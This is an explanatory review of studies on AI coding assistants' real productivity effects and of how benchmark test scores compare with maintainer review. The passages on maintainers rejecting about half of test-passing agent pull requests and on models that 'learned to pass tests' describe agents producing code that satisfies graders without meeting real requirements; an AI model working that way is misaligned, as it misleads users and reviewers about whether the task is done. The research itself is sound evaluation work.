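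Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who used Copilot because of the offer. This is roughly the difference in output between the two groups divided by the difference in their Copilot use. For example, if the group with access completes 10% more pull requests, and 40% of that group uses Copilot while nobody else does, the estimated effect on users is 10/0.4, or 25%. The division also enlarges random error. The combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

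A second experiment at Accenture ended early after the company laid off 42% of the participants. Its estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this experiment reduces the combined gain to 21%, so the finding of a gain doesn't depend on leaving it out.

Becker and colleagues object that the number of pull requests can rise without any gain in productivity, for example if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues reply that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Cui and colleagues' evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests from developers who used Copilot. At Accenture, developers who used Copilot tried to compile their code almost twice as often, and the share of successful attempts fell by 17%, which could mean more trial and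 error.

Both results can be right, because the company experiments measured finished work per week and METR measured hours per task. A developer who takes longer on each task can still finish more in a week by spending more of it programming, which is possible if AI makes the work less tiring. Experience may also explain some of the difference, since Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, and METR's developers were unusually expert in their own projects. Weaker AI can't explain METR's result, because the companies found gains with a much weaker tool.

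### Three ways to reconcile the trial with benchmark scores

Early in 2025 the best models could do hour-long programming tasks on their own about half the time, and they made expert programmers no faster. Becker's talk covers three kinds of explanation: the trial may understate what AI can do, benchmarks may overstate it, or the two may measure different things. A simple formula helps to compare them. Suppose a developer first tries a task with AI and starts again by hand if that fails. The average time is then

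time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

A developer needs time T to do a task without AI. With AI, the developer spends time c on prompting, waiting and checking, and the result has a chance p of being good enough to keep. AI saves time on average only if c is less than p × T.

The trial would understate AI's usefulness if c was higher than it needed to be, or p lower. Developers with more practice using AI tools might have prompted and checked faster. Cursor may also have failed to get the best performance from the models. It typically generated only a few thousand tokens (pieces of text) per request, whereas METR puts a lot of effort and computing into getting a model's best performance when it tests one. This is the elicitation problem again, but here it lowers the real-world result, not the benchmark score.

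Benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness if they count solutions that a maintainer would reject, because the time saved depends on how often the code is worth keeping, not just how often it passes the tests. Becker also suggests that developers might need suggestions to be right 95% to 99% of the time before they could accept them without careful checks. That range is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, since a rise in reliability from 50% to 80% would greatly improve a benchmark score while the user would still have to check everything.

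The third explanation is that both measurements are correct but apply to different kinds of work. METR's test suite compares a model with skilled people who are new to the task, as if in their first week at a job. The developers in the trial had years of experience with their code, so their T was small. Their tasks were also connected. Becker gives the example of two tasks, A and B, where AI can do only A. If B requires an understanding of how A was done, the developer may save time by doing both without AI.

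An earlier experiment fits this explanation. As Becker and colleagues describe it, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server that had to pass tests they could see, and those with AI were 56% faster. The task was short and self-contained, much like a benchmark problem. But unlike METR's developers, the participants weren't working on a project they knew deeply, so the task's format may not fully explain the speedup.

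The trial alone isn't enough to choose between the three. It measured people working with AI, while most coding benchmarks measure AI working alone, and c and T have no counterpart in a benchmark score. For the task that takes 60 minutes without AI, the formula gives 71 minutes with AI if AI succeeds half the time and each attempt takes 41 minutes, but also if AI succeeds a fifth of the time and each attempt takes 23 minutes. A benchmark score of 50% would be accurate in the first case and far too high in the second. With the same model and success rate as in the first case, a newcomer who needed three hours for the task without AI would save 49 minutes.

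The recordings and the acceptance rate give only a rough idea of c and p, because developers often used AI for only part of a task and the 44% acceptance rate applies to single suggestions. Testing whether the score itself is too high requires letting an agent do the work alone and judging the result as a maintainer would. METR did this with 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects and found that some of the agent's code passed the tests but wasn't ready to merge.

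## The repeat of the developer trial and later estimates of speed-up

The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and no longer describes how AI affects experienced programmers. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, and its raw results point to a modest speed-up. But METR considers those results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Other estimates from 2026 range from no detectable change to thirteen times the speed, largely because they measure different things.

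### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The procedure was much the same, but more developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

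| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Minutes for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 |
| 10 who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 |

Both new intervals include zero, so the data don't establish that AI saved time. The largest slowdown in either interval is 9%, well below the 19% estimated in the first trial. The returning developers are the more natural comparison with that trial, although its estimate covers all sixteen developers, and the six who didn't return may have differed from the rest. A blogger, TFD (2026), analysed both groups together in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI cut task time by about 6%.

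### Missing developers and missing tasks

A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. One participant in the first trial wanted to help again but was torn because they liked using AI so much. The developers who declined to take part probably expected the most from AI, and if they were right, the trial's estimate of the average speed-up is too low.

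Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Even one such omission can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without it and two with it. The whole list takes 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no effect.

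METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer might agree to work without AI for $150 an hour but not for $50, so the cut probably made both kinds of selection worse. It also makes the trials harder to compare, since the results may differ partly because of who agreed to take part. METR believes that developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay.

Agents made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken. Counting the whole wait makes AI look too slow, while counting only the minutes spent on prompts makes it look too fast because it leaves out the time lost switching between tasks.

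Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the hardest ones, the tasks left in the no-AI group were easier than those in the AI group, and the trial again understates the benefit of AI. Adjusting for the developers' time forecasts helps only as far as they foresaw the difficulty. Other developers said that having AI changed the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, which could bias the result in either direction.

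METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up. That conclusion depends on developers being roughly right about which tasks AI speeds up, and there is only modest evidence that they are. In the first trial, developers had some sense of where AI would help, even though they were badly wrong about its average effect. In the new data, TFD found a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, so the true gap is probably smaller.

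TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled those AI had helped most in the trial. This raised the estimated speed-up to about 20%. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that selection can hide a doubling of speed only if the missing tasks are very unlike the submitted ones. Some missing tasks evidently are, such as the 20-hour job that AI does in two hours. METR expects that a minority of tasks and developers are missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI.

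### Three kinds of uplift

Even a trial that captured every task would have to settle which tasks should count, because people who have an agent take on different work. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift, or improvement due to AI. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster someone can do the work they would have done before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their current work would take without it. Uplift in value compares how much their work is worth with and without AI. Under certain assumptions,

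uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose a programmer spends four hours of an eight-hour day on coding and four on documentation, and AI makes coding twice as fast. The same work now takes 2 + 4 = 6 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33x. Because coding is now faster, the programmer switches to six hours of coding and two of documentation. Without AI, that new day's work would take 12 + 2 = 14 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 14/8, or 1.75x.

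The uplift in value must lie between 1.33 and 1.75 if the programmer chooses well. With AI, they could have kept the old mix and done 1.33 times as much of everything, so the mix they chose instead must be worth at least that much. Without AI, they could have finished 8/14 of the new mix in a day. They did the old mix instead, so it was worth at least 8/14 as much as the new day's work, which means the new work is worth at most 1.75 times as much as the old.

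Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the general result in *Formal Uplift*. It assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. It also assumes that people correctly judge how much AI speeds up each task, which METR's first trial gives reason to doubt. A programmer who wrongly believes that AI has doubled their coding speed may spend more time on coding and produce less of value. METR accepts that mistakes like this could reverse the order.

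The three measures differ more as AI gets better at some tasks but not others. In another of METR's examples, a document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Under one plausible formula for their combined value, uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick. One *Formal Uplift* author started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each would have taken months to build by hand, so the time saved is very large. But he had hardly built any such apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. Tasks like these could make people feel several times more productive while the value of their work rises only a little.

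### Surveys and transcripts

For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how AI had changed the value and speed of their work. The median respondent said that AI had made their work three times as fast and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The theory predicts this gap if people have moved towards tasks that AI does quickly. On one of the value questions, the median answer was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x.

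METR considers averages this high plausible but sees several reasons to doubt them. Its first trial, which was under way in March 2025, measured a slowdown while developers believed they were working faster. Its own employees, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may be more realistic than others or may have become too cautious, and METR weakly favours the first explanation. It also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

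The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views on AI. In addition, two questions that should have produced equivalent answers produced noticeably different ones. The survey is good evidence that technical workers believe AI helps them more than it did a year earlier, but weak evidence of how much it helps.

Speed-up can also be estimated from records of people's sessions with an agent, without asking people to estimate it themselves. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A model judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and METR divided this by the time the person actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft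 upper bound, because the transcripts leave out work done without AI and include some Cadillac tasks. The judge's estimates are also imprecise. They were on average within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, with occasional larger errors.

The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Developers in METR's trials did their tasks one at a time, so the trials may not measure this source of speed-up. Running more agents doesn't necessarily produce more value, though, since the extra tasks may be less important.

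Epoch AI adapted the method to 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It looked for days on which someone's merged code would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours to write by hand. Such days made up 2% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. The growth suggests that AI is doing more of the work, but the three models that Epoch AI used as judges often gave widely different estimates of the hours. As with METR's transcripts, the result is only an upper bound on the time saved.

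### Company records

Companies can also compare how much their engineers finish before and after adopting a tool. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. It uses the output of engineers who tried neither tool to estimate how much early adopters would have produced without the tools. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade over four months. Microsoft engineers already had other versions of Copilot, so the figure measures the benefit of adding these agents to existing AI tools.

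The engineers chose whether to adopt, and those who did may have been entering a busier period anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a made-up rollout date in October 2025 and found almost no effect, so long-standing differences between the groups are a less likely explanation. The authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a very similar gain in a much broader sample. They compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. But finished work, as recorded in the firms' task-tracking systems, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code review seems to be the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more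 comments, and led to more requests for changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Coding activity rose by up to 180% among developers who used AI, but they started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

These results make it harder to check a benchmark against field data. A coding benchmark measures whether a model can write code that works. Even if its score is accurate, output may hardly change if the firm has too few reviewers. The benchmark would be at fault if reviews took longer because the code had defects that automatic tests miss. Chen and Stratton's data show more revisions, which fits that explanation, but reviewers may just have had more code to read.

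### Comparing models when nobody works without AI

If hardly anyone will work without AI, field studies lose the comparison they need to measure how useful a model is overall. Researchers can still compare people who use different models, to test whether those using models with higher benchmark scores finish more work.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used an accidental experiment. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, while Fable 5 scored 80.0%. Hua followed 297 of these users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

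This is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it looks. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users merged about 93% of their pull requests within a week. A rise of 4.3 points would eliminate more than half of the remaining 7%, so Hua's interval is consistent with a substantial improvement. In a sample Hua checked, the authors themselves merged 95% of the pull requests, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. After access returned, only 27% of these users' pull requests named Fable 5, which dilutes any effect in the comparison.

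Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades, with benchmark gains of between 5 and 18 points. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), which leaves much less room for an undetected gain, although these developers chose when to switch. Merged pull requests per week, which have no such ceiling, didn't rise significantly either. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. In that case, the new model may solve harder problems, as the benchmark indicates, but those problems are rare in the work that people give it.

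METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a large difference between models on a harder task. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them each eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a script that fine-tunes an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

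The two results are compatible, since Opus 4.6 is older than the model in Hua's comparison and METR's task left room for improvement throughout the eight hours. METR's design also avoids most of the selection problems of its second trial, because everyone has AI and nobody can withhold a task. But it does this by giving everyone the same task with a number to improve, which is close to a benchmark's format. The first trial was a useful check on benchmarks because developers brought work from their own projects, which they don't do in this design.

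## The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

Field studies can't easily separate the quality of a model's code from the way people use it. METR avoided this problem in two studies by grading code that agents had written alone twice, once with automatic tests and once by human review. Since the tasks and code were the same, only the grading could explain a difference. In the larger study, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they also rejected good human code. This is strong evidence that test scores overstate how much of an agent's code is ready to use, but there is only weak evidence that the overstatement is growing.

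### Eighteen tasks from the developer trial

In August 2025, METR published a study of 18 tasks from its first developer trial, 15 from stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python library for testing code. Each task had taken a human developer between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks in a basic scaffold, without seeing the tests the human author had written. METR excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub.

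The agent's code passed the human author's tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR staff then took one random run from each of 15 tasks and checked its code for five kinds of fault. None of the 15 runs had produced code that was ready to merge, although four had passed every test.

| Fault | Changes that passed the tests | Changes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
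| Too few tests written by the agent | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Errors in formatting, style or type declarations | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

Faults outside the core function were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in changes that failed. The test result was therefore a weak indicator of the quality of the rest of the work, though four changes are too few to be sure.

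One of the stdlib tasks was to write a function that cuts a string into pieces without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed the human author's 26 tests. But the agent had written its own code to count the characters when the project already had a function for that, and it had added unnecessary type checks. The agent's tests, documentation and formatting were also below standard. METR estimated that someone could fix all this in 15 minutes.

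METR estimated that the four passing changes would need an average of 26 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes. So code that isn't ready to merge can still save a developer time. These are rough guesses because METR staff compared the agent's code with the human solution and did not time any repairs.

The study is too small to estimate how often code that passes the tests is ready to merge. If half of all passing changes were ready, a random sample of four would contain none about one time in sixteen. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the two projects, which are large and have strict rules about tests and documentation. METR picked tasks with many human-written tests, so the tasks may have been more clearly defined than usual.

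### How maintainers reviewed 296 changes

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, March 2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The code came from earlier runs by Epoch AI. The models' test scores on these 95 issues were close to their scores on the full benchmark, so the sample was probably not unusually hard or easy.

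The human solutions were also much smaller than in the first study, changing about 17 lines on average compared with more than 500 in August. This difference in size alone could explain why maintainers accepted some of the AI's changes in March when METR's staff had accepted none.

METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. Ignoring missing tests makes the review more lenient than a real one. In the August study, every change that passed the human author's tests included too few tests of its own.

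The main results cover 265 changes that passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted all failing changes as rejected, which would be unfair to the models if the tests often failed good code. The maintainers therefore reviewed 31 failing changes on 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had failed a valid solution. Those 31 were not a random sample, but correcting for the error rate found in them hardly changes the results.

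### The human baseline

A maintainer might reject a change that a colleague would accept. To measure this, METR also submitted 47 of the original human changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections must have been minor.

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Every human change passes the benchmark's tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

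Averaged over the five models, about 56% of changes passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 21%. The gap is 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7. Of the changes that passed the tests, maintainers accepted between about a third and a half, depending on the model, compared with 68% of the human changes.

The division gives the right answer if maintainers reject 32% of good changes at random and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad changes, the adjusted score overstates the models' performance. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's standard error doesn't account for this. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would still leave a large adjusted gap of about 18 to 30 points.

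Minor objections don't explain the gap either. METR repeated the analysis with a lower standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met it. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

### Why maintainers rejected code that passed

Some rejections were for code that did not work. The maintainers said that it failed to solve the reported problem or broke something else in the project, which are the faults that tests are supposed to catch. Other rejections were for poor quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The mix changed from model to model:

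- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had faults in their core function.
- Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 had much worse code quality than the Anthropic models of its time.

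This pattern suggests that models learned to pass tests before they learned to write code that maintainers would accept. Training on tasks that a program can grade would naturally produce this pattern, though METR's data can't show the cause.

The maintainers could not run the code against the project's tests, so they may sometimes have mistaken working code for broken code. But other work confirms that the benchmark's tests miss real bugs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) examined 60 changes to the web framework Django that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a stricter set. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 52 were wrong. The other eight were correct, and had failed the stricter tests mostly over details that the issue never specified. Of 30 changes that had passed both sets, three were also wrong because they mishandled an input that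 neither set covered. The researchers deliberately chose many wrong changes, so these numbers don't show how often wrong code passes the benchmark's tests.

Automated tests can also check some of what maintainers ask for in review. *SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a benchmark that turns reviewers' requirements, such as compatibility, into a separate set of tests. Many repairs that passed the ordinary tests failed these. So part of the gap in METR's study comes from requirements that SWE-bench's tests don't check. Better tests could close that part, though readability and good design are harder to test automatically.

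Maintainers also miss faults. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests after projects had merged them, and compared them with human-written ones in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. Agents and people may take on different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference. Still, merged code can have faults, so METR's acceptance rates may overstate the quality of the models' code.

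### Level, ranking and trend

METR also converted both kinds of grade into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to do it, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The table shows how many of about 95 changes passed the tests and the horizons METR estimated from each kind of grade.

| Model | Changes that passed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
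|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is six or seven times as long when its code is judged by tests as when it is judged by maintainers. The direction of this difference is reliable, but SWE-bench tasks vary so little in length that METR had to extend its fitted curves well beyond most of the data, which makes the exact numbers unreliable.

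The choice of grader also affects the ranking. GPT-5 ranks second on tests, but on maintainers' grades it ties for last with a model more than a year older. These horizons are too uncertain to establish the order, but GPT-5's poor code quality supports its lower ranking. Among the Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks last and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on both measures. A test score can therefore track one developer's progress fairly well but mislead a buyer comparing models from two developers.

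The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), but this difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The estimate also depends on which projects and models are in the sample. In the table below, a positive number in the last column means that the gap grew.

| Sample | Gap in points (standard error) | Change in gap per year (standard error) |
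|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |

Every row shows the gap, but not all of them show it growing. The growth estimate becomes very uncertain when METR excludes GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark when it came out. Five models are too few to tell a steady rise in acceptance from a single jump followed by a plateau.

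Even if the gap did grow by 9.6 points a year, test scores may not have become proportionally more misleading. Suppose that maintainers always accept 55% of the changes that pass the tests, after the adjustment. The share of changes that passed rose from about 32% to 66% over about 15 months, so acceptance would have risen from about 17% to 36%. The gap would then have grown from about 14 points to 30, or roughly 12 points a year, which is slightly more than METR measured. The data are therefore consistent with a little over half of passing changes being good enough, for old and new models alike. If so, test scores are roughly right for comparing the relative progress of models, but they overstate the share of issues solved by nearly a factor of two.

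METR says its results make the slowdown in its first trial slightly less surprising. AI saves time on an hour-long task only if prompting, waiting and checking take less than 60 minutes multiplied by the chance of getting usable code. That limit is about 34 minutes if the chance is 56%, the average test score, and 19 minutes if it is about 32%, the adjusted acceptance rate. This calculation treats rejected code as worthless, which is too pessimistic if a few minutes of repairs would make it acceptable.

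### What METR does not claim

METR claims that a reader who takes a benchmark score at face value may overestimate how useful agents are without further elicitation or human feedback. It does not claim that agents are incapable of passing a maintainer's review, and thinks that better prompts and more elicitation could probably solve many of the quality problems. It also does not claim to compare AI with people under equal conditions, and it does not argue that benchmarks are uninformative or that nobody should use them to compare models.

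The most important limitation is that the agents had only one attempt. Human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, and the human changes in the baseline had already been through that process. A maintainer's request for changes can be minor enough for an agent to fix immediately. METR suggests that a future study compare how long agents and people take to reach a finished change. That would measure usefulness better, because a trivial correction would add little time.

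Better instructions might help, but in the August study, 11 of the 15 changes had errors in formatting, style or types even though the prompt told the agent to run the project's formatting checks. That agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was an early one, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

The maintainers also lacked continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request. METR told them that the code had passed tests and asked them to do their best without the checks. It is unclear which way this affects the result, because reviewers may have missed bugs or been more suspicious of code they couldn't run. In real work, automatic checks would have flagged many style errors before a person saw the code.

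The issues were also old, so maintainers may have judged the code by current standards. The human baseline should correct for much of that, since the human changes were as old as the issues. But it can't correct for the possibility that maintainers remembered a human change from the project's history and accepted it more readily, which would make the AI's changes look worse by comparison. Maintainers still rejected almost a third of the human changes, so recognition can't have guaranteed approval.

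Maintainers may also have guessed which changes came from AI and judged them more harshly. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) surveyed developers and found them less willing to accept AI-written revisions without an explanation, even when all automatic checks had passed. For code restructuring, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. The survey asked about the AI version second and worded the question differently, so its authors treat the difference as an upper bound on the effect of authorship. A similar bias could explain part of METR's gap, but not code that fails to solve the problem.

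Maintainers saw the same issue several times with code from different models, and could have become stricter or more lenient as they went. METR tested for this and found no sign of it. Only four people reviewed the code, which is a larger worry. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the 43-point gap for pytest could reflect a strict reviewer as much as the project itself.

### Results for newer models

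The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the review with later models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's experiments as evidence that high-scoring models often write code that maintainers would not accept. For the benchmark's first version, more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and turned their standards into grading criteria.

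Tests check most of the behaviour, and a model judge assesses qualities such as readability. Some criteria are "blockers", which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

One task asks for a new function that prints warnings and asks that the program use it for every warning. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. This counted as a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. A test of the program's current output could not have detected the problem, since that output was correct.

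Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks in June 2026 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores differ from acceptance rates because a change with no blocking fault can still lose points for style. The share of changes with no blocking fault is therefore at least as high as the score.

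The results suggest that much newer models still often fall short of what maintainers want, but they don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. FrontierCode's tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, and its short prompts leave agents to work out unstated requirements. Either difference could lower scores, as could the stricter grading. The standard may also be higher than that of a real review. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and its audits frequently found edge cases that the merged change had missed. Some human code that passed a real review would probably fail these criteria. Grading the original human changes the same way, as METR did with its 47, would show how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

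## Faulty tests and leaked answers in coding benchmarks

Bad tests, or answers that models saw during training, could also make scores misleading, and this is a simpler explanation than format. If that were the whole problem, better tests and fresh tasks would solve it. Audits of the leading coding benchmarks have found many such faults, which can raise or lower scores. Some are accidents that are easy to repair, while others come from turning people's joint work into clean tests.

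### How an accepted pull request becomes a task

SWE-bench uses merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. The code change in each pull request became the reference solution, or "gold patch", and the test changes became the hidden tests.

The contributor wrote those tests to check one particular fix. The tests didn't have to accept every other correct fix or catch every wrong one, since a maintainer would also read the code, but benchmark tests need to do both.

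One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue asking for its diagrams to show type hints, and the merged fix added a function named get_annotation. The tests import that function by name, but that name isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a SymPy task, the tests cover all three problems fixed in the original pull request, but the benchmark's description covers only one.

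Tests can also be too loose. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task in which the code must send a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tries only a text password, so 25 patches passed without handling any other kind.

When OpenAI selected the Verified subset in 2024, it looked mainly for faults that lower scores, such as tests that reject valid solutions. It had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and used the harshest rating. They flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for this or other reasons. Reviewers could comment that a test was easy to game, but they didn't rate every task for this. The screening therefore probably missed most of the faults that raise scores, although it removed many that lower them.

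### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to drop the benchmark to faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any problem they raised. Of the audited tasks, 59.4% had major faults: 35.5% had tests that required unstated implementation details, 18.8% had tests for features the task didn't ask for, and 5.1% had other problems.

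OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Eight months earlier, Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had put the share of invalid tasks lower, at 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised it to 10%.

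OpenAI's reviewers found fault with 59% of the tasks they checked. Epoch AI's reviewers tried to be strict but found fault with only 35% of theirs. The number of reviewers may explain some of the difference, since six people are more likely to notice a problem than a smaller group. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but its page, *SWE-bench Verified*, doesn't explain the label and still repeats the 5% to 10% estimate.

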